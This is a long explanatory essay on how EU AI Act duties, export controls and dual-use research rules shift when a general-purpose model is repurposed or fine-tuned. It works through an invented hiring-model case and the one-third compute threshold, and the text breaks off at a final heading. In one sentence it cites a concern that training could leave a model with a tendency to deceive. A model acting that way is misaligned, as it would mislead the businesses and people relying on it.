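# How legal duties change when general-purpose AI is put to a new end use

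## What it means to regulate a general-purpose model by its end use

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chat assistant, can competently do a wide range of tasks, and firms can build it into many products. The same model can draft a letter, rank job applicants, sift intelligence reports or suggest the next step in a laboratory protocol. The law treats employment, defence and dangerous biology separately, and many of its rules depend on a product's end use, meaning what somebody actually uses it for rather than what it is or can do. The duties around a model can therefore change while the model stays the same. A move from one legal category to another that changes these duties is a reclassification.

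The most elaborate rules of this kind are in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation amended in 2026. US and EU export controls govern which goods, software and technology may go abroad, and to whom. The United States also has rules for dual-use research, meaning research with legitimate ends whose results could also cause serious harm.

Older AI was easier to regulate by end use because developers trained each system for one task, such as screening tenants, and everyone involved knew what it was. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that the concerns about such systems were also similar across fields: unfairness, opacity and a lack of accountability for bad decisions. With a general-purpose model, the concerns vary by use. In hiring, the concern is still discrimination, but in children's stories it is unsuitable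 content, in legal drafting it is invented facts and leaked client secrets, and in programming it is insecure code. These products have little in common beyond technical features such as the size of the underlying model, and a regulator can infer little about any particular harm from size.

### Four things a rule can look at

Some rules depend on what an item is. Export authorities keep control lists that describe items by their technical characteristics, and the AI Act uses training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a systemic-risk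 model, meaning one of the most capable, and its provider takes on extra duties of testing, incident reporting and security.

Compute is an attractive measure mainly because a developer can estimate it before anyone has used the model. The Commission nonetheless calls it an "imperfect proxy". In one of its examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the compute threshold but is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. A compute threshold can also miss important models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many larger rivals at coding and mathematics. It would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a Californian bill (later vetoed) that covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

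A model's capabilities are a closer indicator of danger than the compute used to train it, but they are harder to establish. The European Commission may designate a model as systemic-risk below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. There is good reason to consider capabilities because, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, training fixes them and every product built on the model inherits them. But somebody has to measure them, and Wang and colleagues doubt that benchmark results predict much about real tasks, since prompts and later training alter how a model behaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a statute applies only once a developer has found a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. LawAI's *Commentary* on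 a draft Californian policy report recommends a sensible compromise, with compute as the first filter and capability tests as a complement.

A rule can also depend on what the item is for. The AI Act uses the item's intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The end use can differ. For example, a customer may use a product sold as a writing assistant to rank staff for dismissal. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour may well produce.

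Last, a rule can depend on who receives the item. Some export rules, known as catch-all controls, require a licence because of an item's end use or its end user (the person or body that finally uses it), even if the item is not on any control list. Two identical copies of a file can therefore have different legal status when they are exported. This is awkward for a software company whose business model is to sell the same download to everyone.

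A single law often combines these triggers. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the developer instead. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI.

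### Why lawmakers choose end-use rules, and where the rules strain

The case for end-use rules is that harm depends on context. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a UK government policy paper of February 2024, starts from the premise that the level of risk depends on where and how people use AI. A model that misjudges the tone of an email causes someone a little embarrassment, while the same error in a hiring tool may deprive an applicant of a job. A rule on hiring tools would not apply to the email assistant. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use on its *AI Act* overview page, but says that most AI systems pose little or no risk, so regulating by end use greatly reduces the regulatory burden.

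Rules on use are also harder to avoid by redesign. Wang and colleagues cite EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained crops with commercially useful traits that the rule did not cover. AI developers could similarly design around a compute threshold.

Regulating a general-purpose model by its end use is difficult partly because its maker often cannot know what that use will be, whereas the maker of a tenant-screening tool knows what customers will do with it. Courts seldom hold a supplier liable for harms it could not foresee. Wang and colleagues compare model makers to telephone makers, who are not held responsible for crimes that people plan by phone. The use can also change after the sale, with no new transaction for an authority to inspect. Open-weight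 models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the extreme case. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the first developer's safeguards "do not travel with the weights". It remains unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies such a model for harmful ends.

Schwab and colleagues found that lawmakers have widely accepted this bargain. They coded the provisions bearing on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU. Prohibitions on a person's conduct outnumbered prohibitions on a system's abilities by nearly four to one, and they conclude that enforcement waits until harm occurs. Their ratio counts provisions, so it measures what legislators chose to prohibit, not how often regulators act.

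Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute that end-use rules are the lighter option. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, which would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to employment, among other things. They argue that a firm that merely advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This example counts more against a loose definition of "decision" than against regulating by use. More fundamentally, they object that if training leaves a model with a tendency to deceive, the business using it can neither detect nor repair the fault, so a duty on that business achieves little.

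The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use may be warranted. Wang and colleagues accept technical thresholds where rules on use are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and stems from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. The main question is whether anyone can detect a given danger at the point of use early enough to act, which is often possible with a biased hiring tool but may not be with help towards a biological weapon. American federal policy has lately leaned towards regulating uses. According to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, a White House framework of March 2026 asks Congress to override many state laws on AI development and to shield developers from penalties when third parties use their models unlawfully.

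### Models, systems and two ways of changing them

The distinction between an AI model and an AI system matters a great deal here, though everyday speech ignores it. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes an AI system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents for a clear boundary and found the definitions ambiguous and inconsistent. For today's neural networks, they propose that the model is the trained parameters and the architecture, and the system is the model plus everything else, including whatever handles inputs and outputs. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product, such as a chat assistant, that is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many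 purposes.

Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish between a model and the applications built on it. In the Chinese AlienChat case, a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the content. Italy's data protection authority faced the opposite problem in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. It lifted the block after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, but Sun and colleagues note that the data may have stayed embedded in the model, where no remedy limited to the service could reach it.

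The distinction also separates fine-tuning somebody else's model from redeploying it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, which changes its parameters. Wang and colleagues stress that a firm can do this without knowing how the original developer built the model, and that the developer may not know it has happened. Redeployment leaves the parameters unchanged and uses the model in a new setting, with new instructions, new data or a new customer.

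A general-purpose model can be put to a very different use without being modified. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance staff to design a recruitment system that reads CVs and job descriptions, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist for a human recruiter. The design uses a bought-in general-purpose model at several stages, without fine-tuning. A law that applied only when a model was changed would not cover this use.

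### Who holds which role

The AI Act assigns duties by role. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reduces the main roles to model provider, system provider and deployer. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity. A downstream provider comes between the two and builds a model into its own system. A downstream modifier is anyone other than the original provider who changes a general-purpose model. Lawyers call the whole sequence, from the model's developer to the final user, the value chain. In export law, the central role is the exporter, who sends an item or releases technology across a border and has to ask who will use it and for what.

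One company can hold several of these roles at once, depending on what it does rather than on its contracts or job titles. A firm that fine-tunes a model, sells a product built on it, uses that product in its own offices and ships a copy abroad acts as modifier, provider, deployer and exporter.

The party with a legal duty may not have the information needed to meet it. The UK government gave the hypothetical example of an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool, which runs on a foreign company's model trained on biased hiring records. If a rejected applicant sues, the law commonly places liability on the accountancy firm and only sometimes on the toolmaker, though neither trained the model. Punzi and colleagues describe the same problem under the AI Act, where the downstream provider has to prove that its recruitment system complies but the model's developer holds much of the evidence.

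### An invented case: a hiring model and its other customers

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. A second firm fine-tunes the model to rank job applicants, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP, one six-hundredth of the original compute, and sells it to employers. Later the firm offers the same fine-tuned model to a defence ministry, a research institute abroad and a virology laboratory. Nobody changes the parameters after the fine-tuning.

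| Step | What the item is | What it can do | What it is for | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | Model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Wide range of tasks | No single purpose | Anyone |
| Sale to employers | Same model plus 5 × 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning | Ranks applicants; effect on other abilities unknown | Ranking applicants | Employers |
| Offer to the ministry | Unchanged | Unchanged | Ranking recruits, or sifting intelligence reports | A military body |
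| Offer to the institute | Unchanged | Unchanged | Research | A foreign body |
| Offer to the laboratory | Unchanged | Unchanged | Planning and interpreting experiments | Virologists |

The first sale raises the question of whether the firm has made a new model, a new system, both, or only a new version of the developer's product. Another question is whether a tool that sorts files for a human recruiter counts as high-risk under the AI Act, and which duties then fall on the firm, the employer and the original developer. Because the fine-tuning used very little compute, it also matters whether a small amount of further training can change what a model does, including in ways the firm did not intend.

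The ministry's case raises the questions of whether military use takes the model out of the AI Act altogether and what happens if the ministry later lends the model to the police. The answers may depend on whether the ministry uses the model to rank recruits or to read intercepted messages, and the firm may never learn which.

Sending the model to the institute abroad raises questions of export law. Does the firm need a licence to send a fine-tuned copy of a model whose original weights are already public? Would the answer change if the institute worked for a foreign army, or if its researchers used the model at the firm's office?

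At the virology laboratory, the model might propose changes to a virus that nobody has made yet. Oversight of dual-use research developed around physical experiments. Does it also cover a model's predictions, and if so, does the duty to report fall on the scientist who asked, the laboratory, its funder, or a firm that set out to sell hiring software?

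## How a change of purpose makes an AI system high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's heaviest duties for finished products fall on providers of high-risk AI systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines that purpose, including the context and conditions of use, by the provider's own documents rather than by what customers do with the product.

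The provider has to determine whether an AI system is high-risk before it goes on sale. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can count as high-risk before anyone uses it. A hiring tool, for example, would have to meet the high-risk requirements even if no employer had switched it on yet.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

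Under Article 6, an AI system can qualify as high-risk through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws, or Annex III, a list of sensitive uses.

Under the Annex I route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check that the product meets the legal requirements (a conformity assessment). The 2026 amendments narrowed this route, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under the amendments, a system that only assists users, improves efficiency or adds convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

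Suppose a manufacturer builds a language model into an industrial press to answer questions about the manual. This use ordinarily counts as user assistance. If the manufacturer later uses the model to determine when the press should stop, the model has a safety function, which makes the system high-risk if the press needs outside assessment.

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It covers only the specific uses listed under each area. In education, for example, it includes software that watches students for cheating during an exam, but not software that checks homework for plagiarism. The Commission can add or remove uses by delegated act, which does not require a new law.

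Leaving the final decision to a human does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a system is for, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. If a provider splits a tool into modules that look harmless separately, the Commission assesses them as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same principle to AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of linked actions.

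### The exemption for minor tasks

Some tools with an Annex III use have little influence on decisions. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt a tool that meets any one of four conditions, which the Commission interprets narrowly. The examples below come from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking them, or marking documents as more or less useful |
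| Improving finished human work | Checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flagging a teacher whose marking departs from the usual pattern | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Pointing an official to the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

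A system with an Annex III use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate a person, for instance by predicting their performance at work. In hiring, the people profiled need not be the job applicants. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for deviations from a company's usual hiring decisions. Such a tool could qualify for exemption, but this one does not because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

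A small addition to a product can end its exemption. The Commission would exempt a tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen. The tool is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself, or if it also compares CVs with the description and recommends candidates.

The provider judges all this itself. It must document its reasons and register the exempt system in an EU database, which prospective customers can consult. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can order a provider to correct a wrong classification and can fine one that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

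### How a customer becomes the provider

The company that first supplies an AI system normally has the provider's duties. Article 25(1)(c) extends them to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose AI system, so that it becomes high-risk. No technical change is necessary. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a company that licenses a chat assistant and connects it to its own software. The software sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. This makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, although it has not altered the model.

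The company must then run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, covering foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It must control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and give deployers usable instructions. It must also design the system to keep logs, allow human oversight and be adequately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks.

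The new provider must also set up a quality-management system, complete a conformity assessment, affix the CE mark, register the system, monitor it in use and report serious incidents. For recruitment and most other Annex III uses, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. The original provider may have to help by providing information and access.

Reclassification can also create duties for deployers, some of whom must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using an Annex III system. The Commission is taking comments on a mandatory template for this assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

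### The hiring tool, step by step

The firm in the invented case advertises its fine-tuned model to employers as a tool for ranking job applicants, so its intended purpose is to rank them. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The tool does not qualify for the exemption, because the Commission does not accept ranking as a narrow procedural task or a specific evaluation of a case as a preparatory one. It would not qualify anyway, because it profiles applicants by predicting from personal data how well each would do the job. The tool is therefore high-risk, even though a recruiter chooses whom to hire.

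The firm is a provider under the ordinary definition because it built the system and sells it under its own name. Article 25(1)(c) is not needed, since it covers those who give a new purpose to an existing system, and the firm started from a bare model. The system would be high-risk even if the firm had obtained the same rankings with prompts alone, without fine-tuning. The employers are deployers, and the developer who published the weights is not the provider of the hiring tool.

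If the firm's tool only converted CVs into a standard format and removed duplicates, it would have a good claim to exemption as a narrow procedural task. The firm's sales material would have to be consistent with that limited function, because a promise to "find the best candidates" would make candidate selection part of the tool's intended purpose again.

### Does the seller or the customer set the purpose?

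Unlike the hiring tool, a chat assistant is sold for almost any task. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission considers a system's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documents together. If they present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use, the Commission treats high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where the system's abilities make those uses feasible and foreseeable.

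Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid high-risk classification if the seller's examples or advertising promote those uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many providers advertise general-purpose products for HR, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, so such an exclusion may not protect them.

On a narrower reading, a general assistant has no high-risk purpose until a customer gives it one, and that customer then becomes the provider. Schnurr's recruitment example depends on this reading, since the assistant in it is not high-risk to begin with. Article 25(1)(c) offers some support, because it expressly refers to general-purpose AI systems that are on the market and are not high-risk. On the Commission's view, the only such systems would be those whose sellers had consistently ruled out high-risk uses.

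The definition of intended purpose also favours the narrower reading, since a seller who never mentions recruitment has not obviously specified it as a use. Reasonably foreseeable misuse falls outside the intended purpose, so a use is not intended just because it is foreseeable. The Commission accepts a similar limit in a footnote on procurement, under which a tool for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate a bid from a self-employed person.

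The two readings place a provider's duties on different companies. Suppose a vendor advertises an assistant "for any task at work" and one customer uses it to rank applicants. On the Commission's reading, the vendor was the provider of a high-risk system from the first sale, even if no customer had ever used it to assess a CV. The vendor's risk management would have to consider uses from exam marking to asylum claims. On the narrower reading, the vendor has none of these duties, and the customer takes them on with far less knowledge of the model than the vendor has.

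The Commission's position is strong against a vendor that advertises a high-risk use, because the Act counts promotional material as evidence of purpose, but weaker against a vendor that says nothing about high-risk uses. It makes most sense as a default rule, under which a vendor that wants to keep its system out of the high-risk category has to say so clearly in every document. A customer who puts the system to a high-risk use anyway becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c).

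The Commission may still change its draft guidelines. The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published the draft only on 19 May, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The comment period closed on 23 June. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that there was no formal timetable for adoption, and the 24 November issue of Uuk's newsletter reports no final version. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Neither document will bind the EU's Court of Justice, which ultimately decides what the Act means.

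### The comparison with medical devices

EU medical-device law also relies on the maker's stated purpose, including what appears on the label, in the instructions, and in promotional material and statements (Medical Device Regulation 2017, Article 2(12)). In *Brain Products* (2012), under an earlier directive, the Court of Justice held that equipment for recording brain activity was a medical device only if its manufacturer intended a medical use. A general chatbot is therefore not a medical device merely because it answers questions about symptoms. If its maker promotes it for diagnosing skin cancer, it very probably is one, even if its terms of service exclude that use.

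American law admits more kinds of evidence of a product's intended use. Under the Food and Drug Administration's rule (21 CFR 801.4), a firm's objective intent may appear from its statements, the product's design or the way the firm distributes it. If a device is already lawfully on sale, the firm's knowledge that doctors use it for another purpose does not by itself prove that the firm intends that use.

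Neither rule presumes that a broadly useful product has a medical purpose, so the Commission's draft on AI goes further than both. In the EU, a promise of diagnosis would also make the chatbot high-risk through Annex I, because software that informs diagnostic decisions generally belongs to a class of device that needs outside assessment.

### Uses that nobody planned

Schnurr's harder cases involve no clear decision to enter a high-risk area. In one, a company licenses a chat assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen and rank candidates by hand, but use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider.

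The Commission would exempt, for example, tools that translate, index or extract information from university applications, so a plain summary of a CV may also be exempt as preparatory work. Comparing candidates to judge who is stronger suggests profiling, because it evaluates people from their personal data. But it is doubtful that a few employees using the assistant this way would count as the company changing its intended purpose. This would matter less on the Commission's broad reading, because a vendor that had not limited the assistant's purpose would already have sold a high-risk system, and the company would be its deployer, perhaps without realising.

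Schnurr argues that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and companies that sell or use such assistants would benefit from a high threshold. The concern is still reasonable, because under a low threshold a company whose HR staff use an assistant to summarise CVs would have to carry out a conformity assessment of a product it did not design and cannot inspect. A written policy on what HR staff may ask the assistant to do would be a much cheaper precaution.

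In another case, university teachers use an AI assistant to draft assignments and exam questions from course materials and to write sample solutions. They then mark students' answers by hand against these solutions. Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, and the Commission limits this to assessment that counts towards a grade or qualification.

Drafting questions is probably not a high-risk use. The Commission would exempt a tool that suggests questions for an educator to use in assessing whether a student is ready for a course. The sample solutions are a less clear case, because a mistake in one could cause a whole class to lose marks. They still do not evaluate any particular student, and the teacher can notice and correct the mistake. If the teachers started pasting in students' answers and asking for a grade, that would clearly be on the list of high-risk uses.

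Schnurr also considers a general-purpose assistant whose provider adds planning and the use of external tools, so it can act largely on its own inside an organisation's information systems. Such an agent may end up in a high-risk use that nobody chose. Suppose a manager asks it to fill next month's shifts, and it uses attendance records to assess who is reliable and assigns the work accordingly. Allocating tasks based on individual behaviour is on the Annex III list, but the vendor did not sell the agent for that and the manager did not ask for it.

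Article 25(1)(c) fits this situation badly because it is written for cases where somebody changed the purpose. There is also no earlier conformity assessment to measure the drift against, as there would be for a product that was high-risk from the start. The Commission's rule on linked components does not solve the problem, since it applies only where the linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose.

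The broad reading of intended purpose would at least make the vendor responsible. Holding the vendor responsible is easier to justify here than with the office assistant, because the vendor designed the agent to choose its own steps. The employer also has some control, since it decides which records the agent can access. Schnurr asks the Commission to settle how responsibility should be divided, and to cover systems that drift into high-risk uses through employees' everyday habits.

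### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' notice *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and was to enter into force three days later, less than a week before the original start date for Annex III systems.

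One reason for the delay was a shortage of harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's research service reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

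According to the draft guidelines, which still give the original cut-off of 2 August 2026, the Act applies to high-risk systems supplied before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The design test is poorly suited to a change of purpose, because a customer can turn an old office assistant into a hiring tool without changing its design. If the exemption covered that customer, Article 25(1)(c) would have little effect on the assistants that companies already use.

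## When fine-tuning makes someone the provider of a new model or system

A company can also take on a provider's duties by altering the product itself. The AI Act has separate rules for changes to a general-purpose model and changes to a high-risk system, so a firm that fine-tunes a model and sells the result as a hiring tool has to check both. It may well be the provider of a new system but not of a new model.

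### The one-third threshold for models

According to Recital 97, fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not state how large the change must be. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the Act also does not settle who is responsible afterwards. The European Commission tried to answer both questions in its 2025 guidelines, which are not binding but form the basis for its enforcement. Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

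The modifier may have no way to know or estimate how much compute the developer used. In that case the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not. Fine-tuning with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, as in the invented case, gives these results:

| Original model | Threshold (FLOP) | Fine-tuning with 5 × 10^22 FLOP |
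|---|---|---|
| Trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 200 times below the threshold |
| Trained with 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 | Above the threshold by half |
| Systemic-risk model, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 67 times below the threshold |
| Other general-purpose model, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | Above the threshold by half |

The hypothetical firm is therefore not a model provider. It would have been one if it had used the same compute to fine-tune a general-purpose model trained with less than 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

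Whether a firm crosses the threshold can depend on whether it knows how much compute the developer used to train the original model. Suppose a firm uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The firm is 33 times below the threshold if it knows the developer's figure, but above the threshold if it cannot find it out. The fixed thresholds used when the figure is unknown are set as if the original were the smallest model in its class. This is a cautious default, but it penalises the modifier for lacking information that only the developer can easily provide.

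A modifier can estimate its own compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips comes to about 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the invented firm's fine-tuning would take 100 chips five to six weeks. The firm would need more than 20,000 chips to exceed a third of the original model's compute in that time. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error.

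The Commission counts more kinds of compute for systemic-risk models than for other general-purpose models. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. For a systemic-risk model, it also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including data that the developer discards. If a firm has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

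### What the modifier owes

Below the threshold, a modifier ordinarily has no duties as a model provider. Above it, if the original is not a systemic-risk model, the modifier must write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the modified model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Recital 109 limits these duties to the modification, so the modifier need only document its changes and account for the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

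If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model is one too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, which may be before the training ends. The modifier then has all the extra duties of a systemic-risk provider, including assessing and reducing the risks. The Commission explicitly limits a modifier's duties to the modification itself only for documentation, copyright and training data. A modifier should therefore expect to assess the systemic risk of the whole modified model. The risk of the modification alone would be hard to assess anyway.

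Companies that modify a model for their own use may escape these duties. Schnurr notes that, under Recital 97, the duties do not apply to a company's own model if it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exception does not cover systemic-risk models. An employer that heavily fine-tuned a small model to rank its own job applicants would not qualify, because the ranking affects the applicants' rights. A bank's back-office model may gradually become essential to a service for its customers, and Schnurr points out that the bank would then lose the exception even if it never supplied the model to anyone.

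The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers for breaching them began a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by compliance professionals, finds it unclear what duties a firm has if it significantly modifies one of these older models during the transition. The firm may have to document its changes before the original developer has documented the model.

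### The developer's own later training

The one-third threshold applies only to outsiders, meaning anyone other than the model's provider or those acting for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and includes any later development by or for the provider, even after release. If the developer in the invented case used another 3 × 10^25 FLOP for further training, doubling the total, it would legally still have the same model, whereas an outsider that did the same would be the provider of a new one.

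Sometimes it is hard to tell whether the developer or an outsider has modified the model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface, where the customer supplies the data and the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would often make the developer the modifier.

The Commission adopted the same-model rule because developers compress models, merge them and train new ones on their outputs, which makes it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. A stronger justification is that the developer already has continuing duties for the model. It must update the documentation and, for a systemic-risk model, continually reassess the risks. Treating the developer's modified version as a new model would mostly duplicate its paperwork. But when an outsider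 modifies the model, nobody has to document the change unless the outsider does.

A developer cannot use the same-model rule to avoid the systemic-risk category by training in stages, because the compute adds up. If it trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and it must notify the Commission. If an outsider added the same 2 × 10^24 FLOP instead, the total would be the same, but the outsider would have used only 22% of the original compute, so it would not be a provider under the compute indicator. The developer would not be responsible for the outsider's training either. The Act would presume the result to be a systemic-risk model, but nobody would clearly have the resulting duties.

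The Commission could close this gap by applying its general test, since a modification that takes a model past the systemic-risk threshold arguably changes its systemic risk significantly. The guidelines do not discuss this case, nor do they explain how to treat a chain of firms that each modify the previous firm's version while staying under the one-third threshold.

### Whether a third of the original compute is the right measure

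The European Commission chose a relative threshold so that models of different sizes would receive equal treatment. For many large language models, training compute is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Training on the same data therefore takes more compute with a larger model, and a fixed threshold would more easily catch modifications of large models.

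This reasoning supports a threshold that rises with the number of parameters, but the Commission's threshold also rises with the amount of data the original developer used. When a firm retrains all of a model's parameters, their number doesn't change and cancels out of the comparison. In effect, the one-third rule then makes the firm a provider if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. Two of the Commission's examples are language models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, whose developers used 18 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. A modifier could train the first on almost 6 trillion more tokens, or the second on almost 12 trillion more, without becoming a provider. The two models are similar in size, so the need to treat large and small models equally does not explain this difference.

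The threshold makes more sense as a rule about documentation. If a firm adds 5 × 10^22 FLOP to a model trained with 10^23, it has done a third of the finished model's training, and the original developer cannot describe that part. If the firm adds the same amount to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, its share is less than 0.2%, and the developer's documentation still covers nearly all the training.

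The threshold is much less convincing as a rule about danger. A larger model is probably more capable than a smaller one, and a firm could remove its safeguards with less than a third of its training compute. The Commission plausibly argues that a very large modification is likely to change a model significantly. But excusing firms that make small modifications is safe only if those modifications leave the model largely unchanged. That does not follow from the Commission's argument, and whether it is true is an empirical question.

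The Commission also reasons that the developer of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification would change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including any harmful fine-tuning that a customer could do cheaply. That demand is fair for a developer that controls its weights. A developer that has published them can consider the risk before release but do little afterwards.

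Endal and colleagues object that the compute threshold may miss modifications that use little compute but change a model's risks, and that downstream firms may struggle to measure the compute they use. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The threshold is only indicative, so a small modification that significantly changed a model's systemic risk could still make the modifier a provider. Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, whom Endal and colleagues cite, would look directly at changes in risk and behaviour. A firm that relies on compute alone therefore takes some legal risk, although the Commission seems unlikely to pursue a modifier hundreds of times below the threshold without strong evidence of harm.

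### Products that add no training

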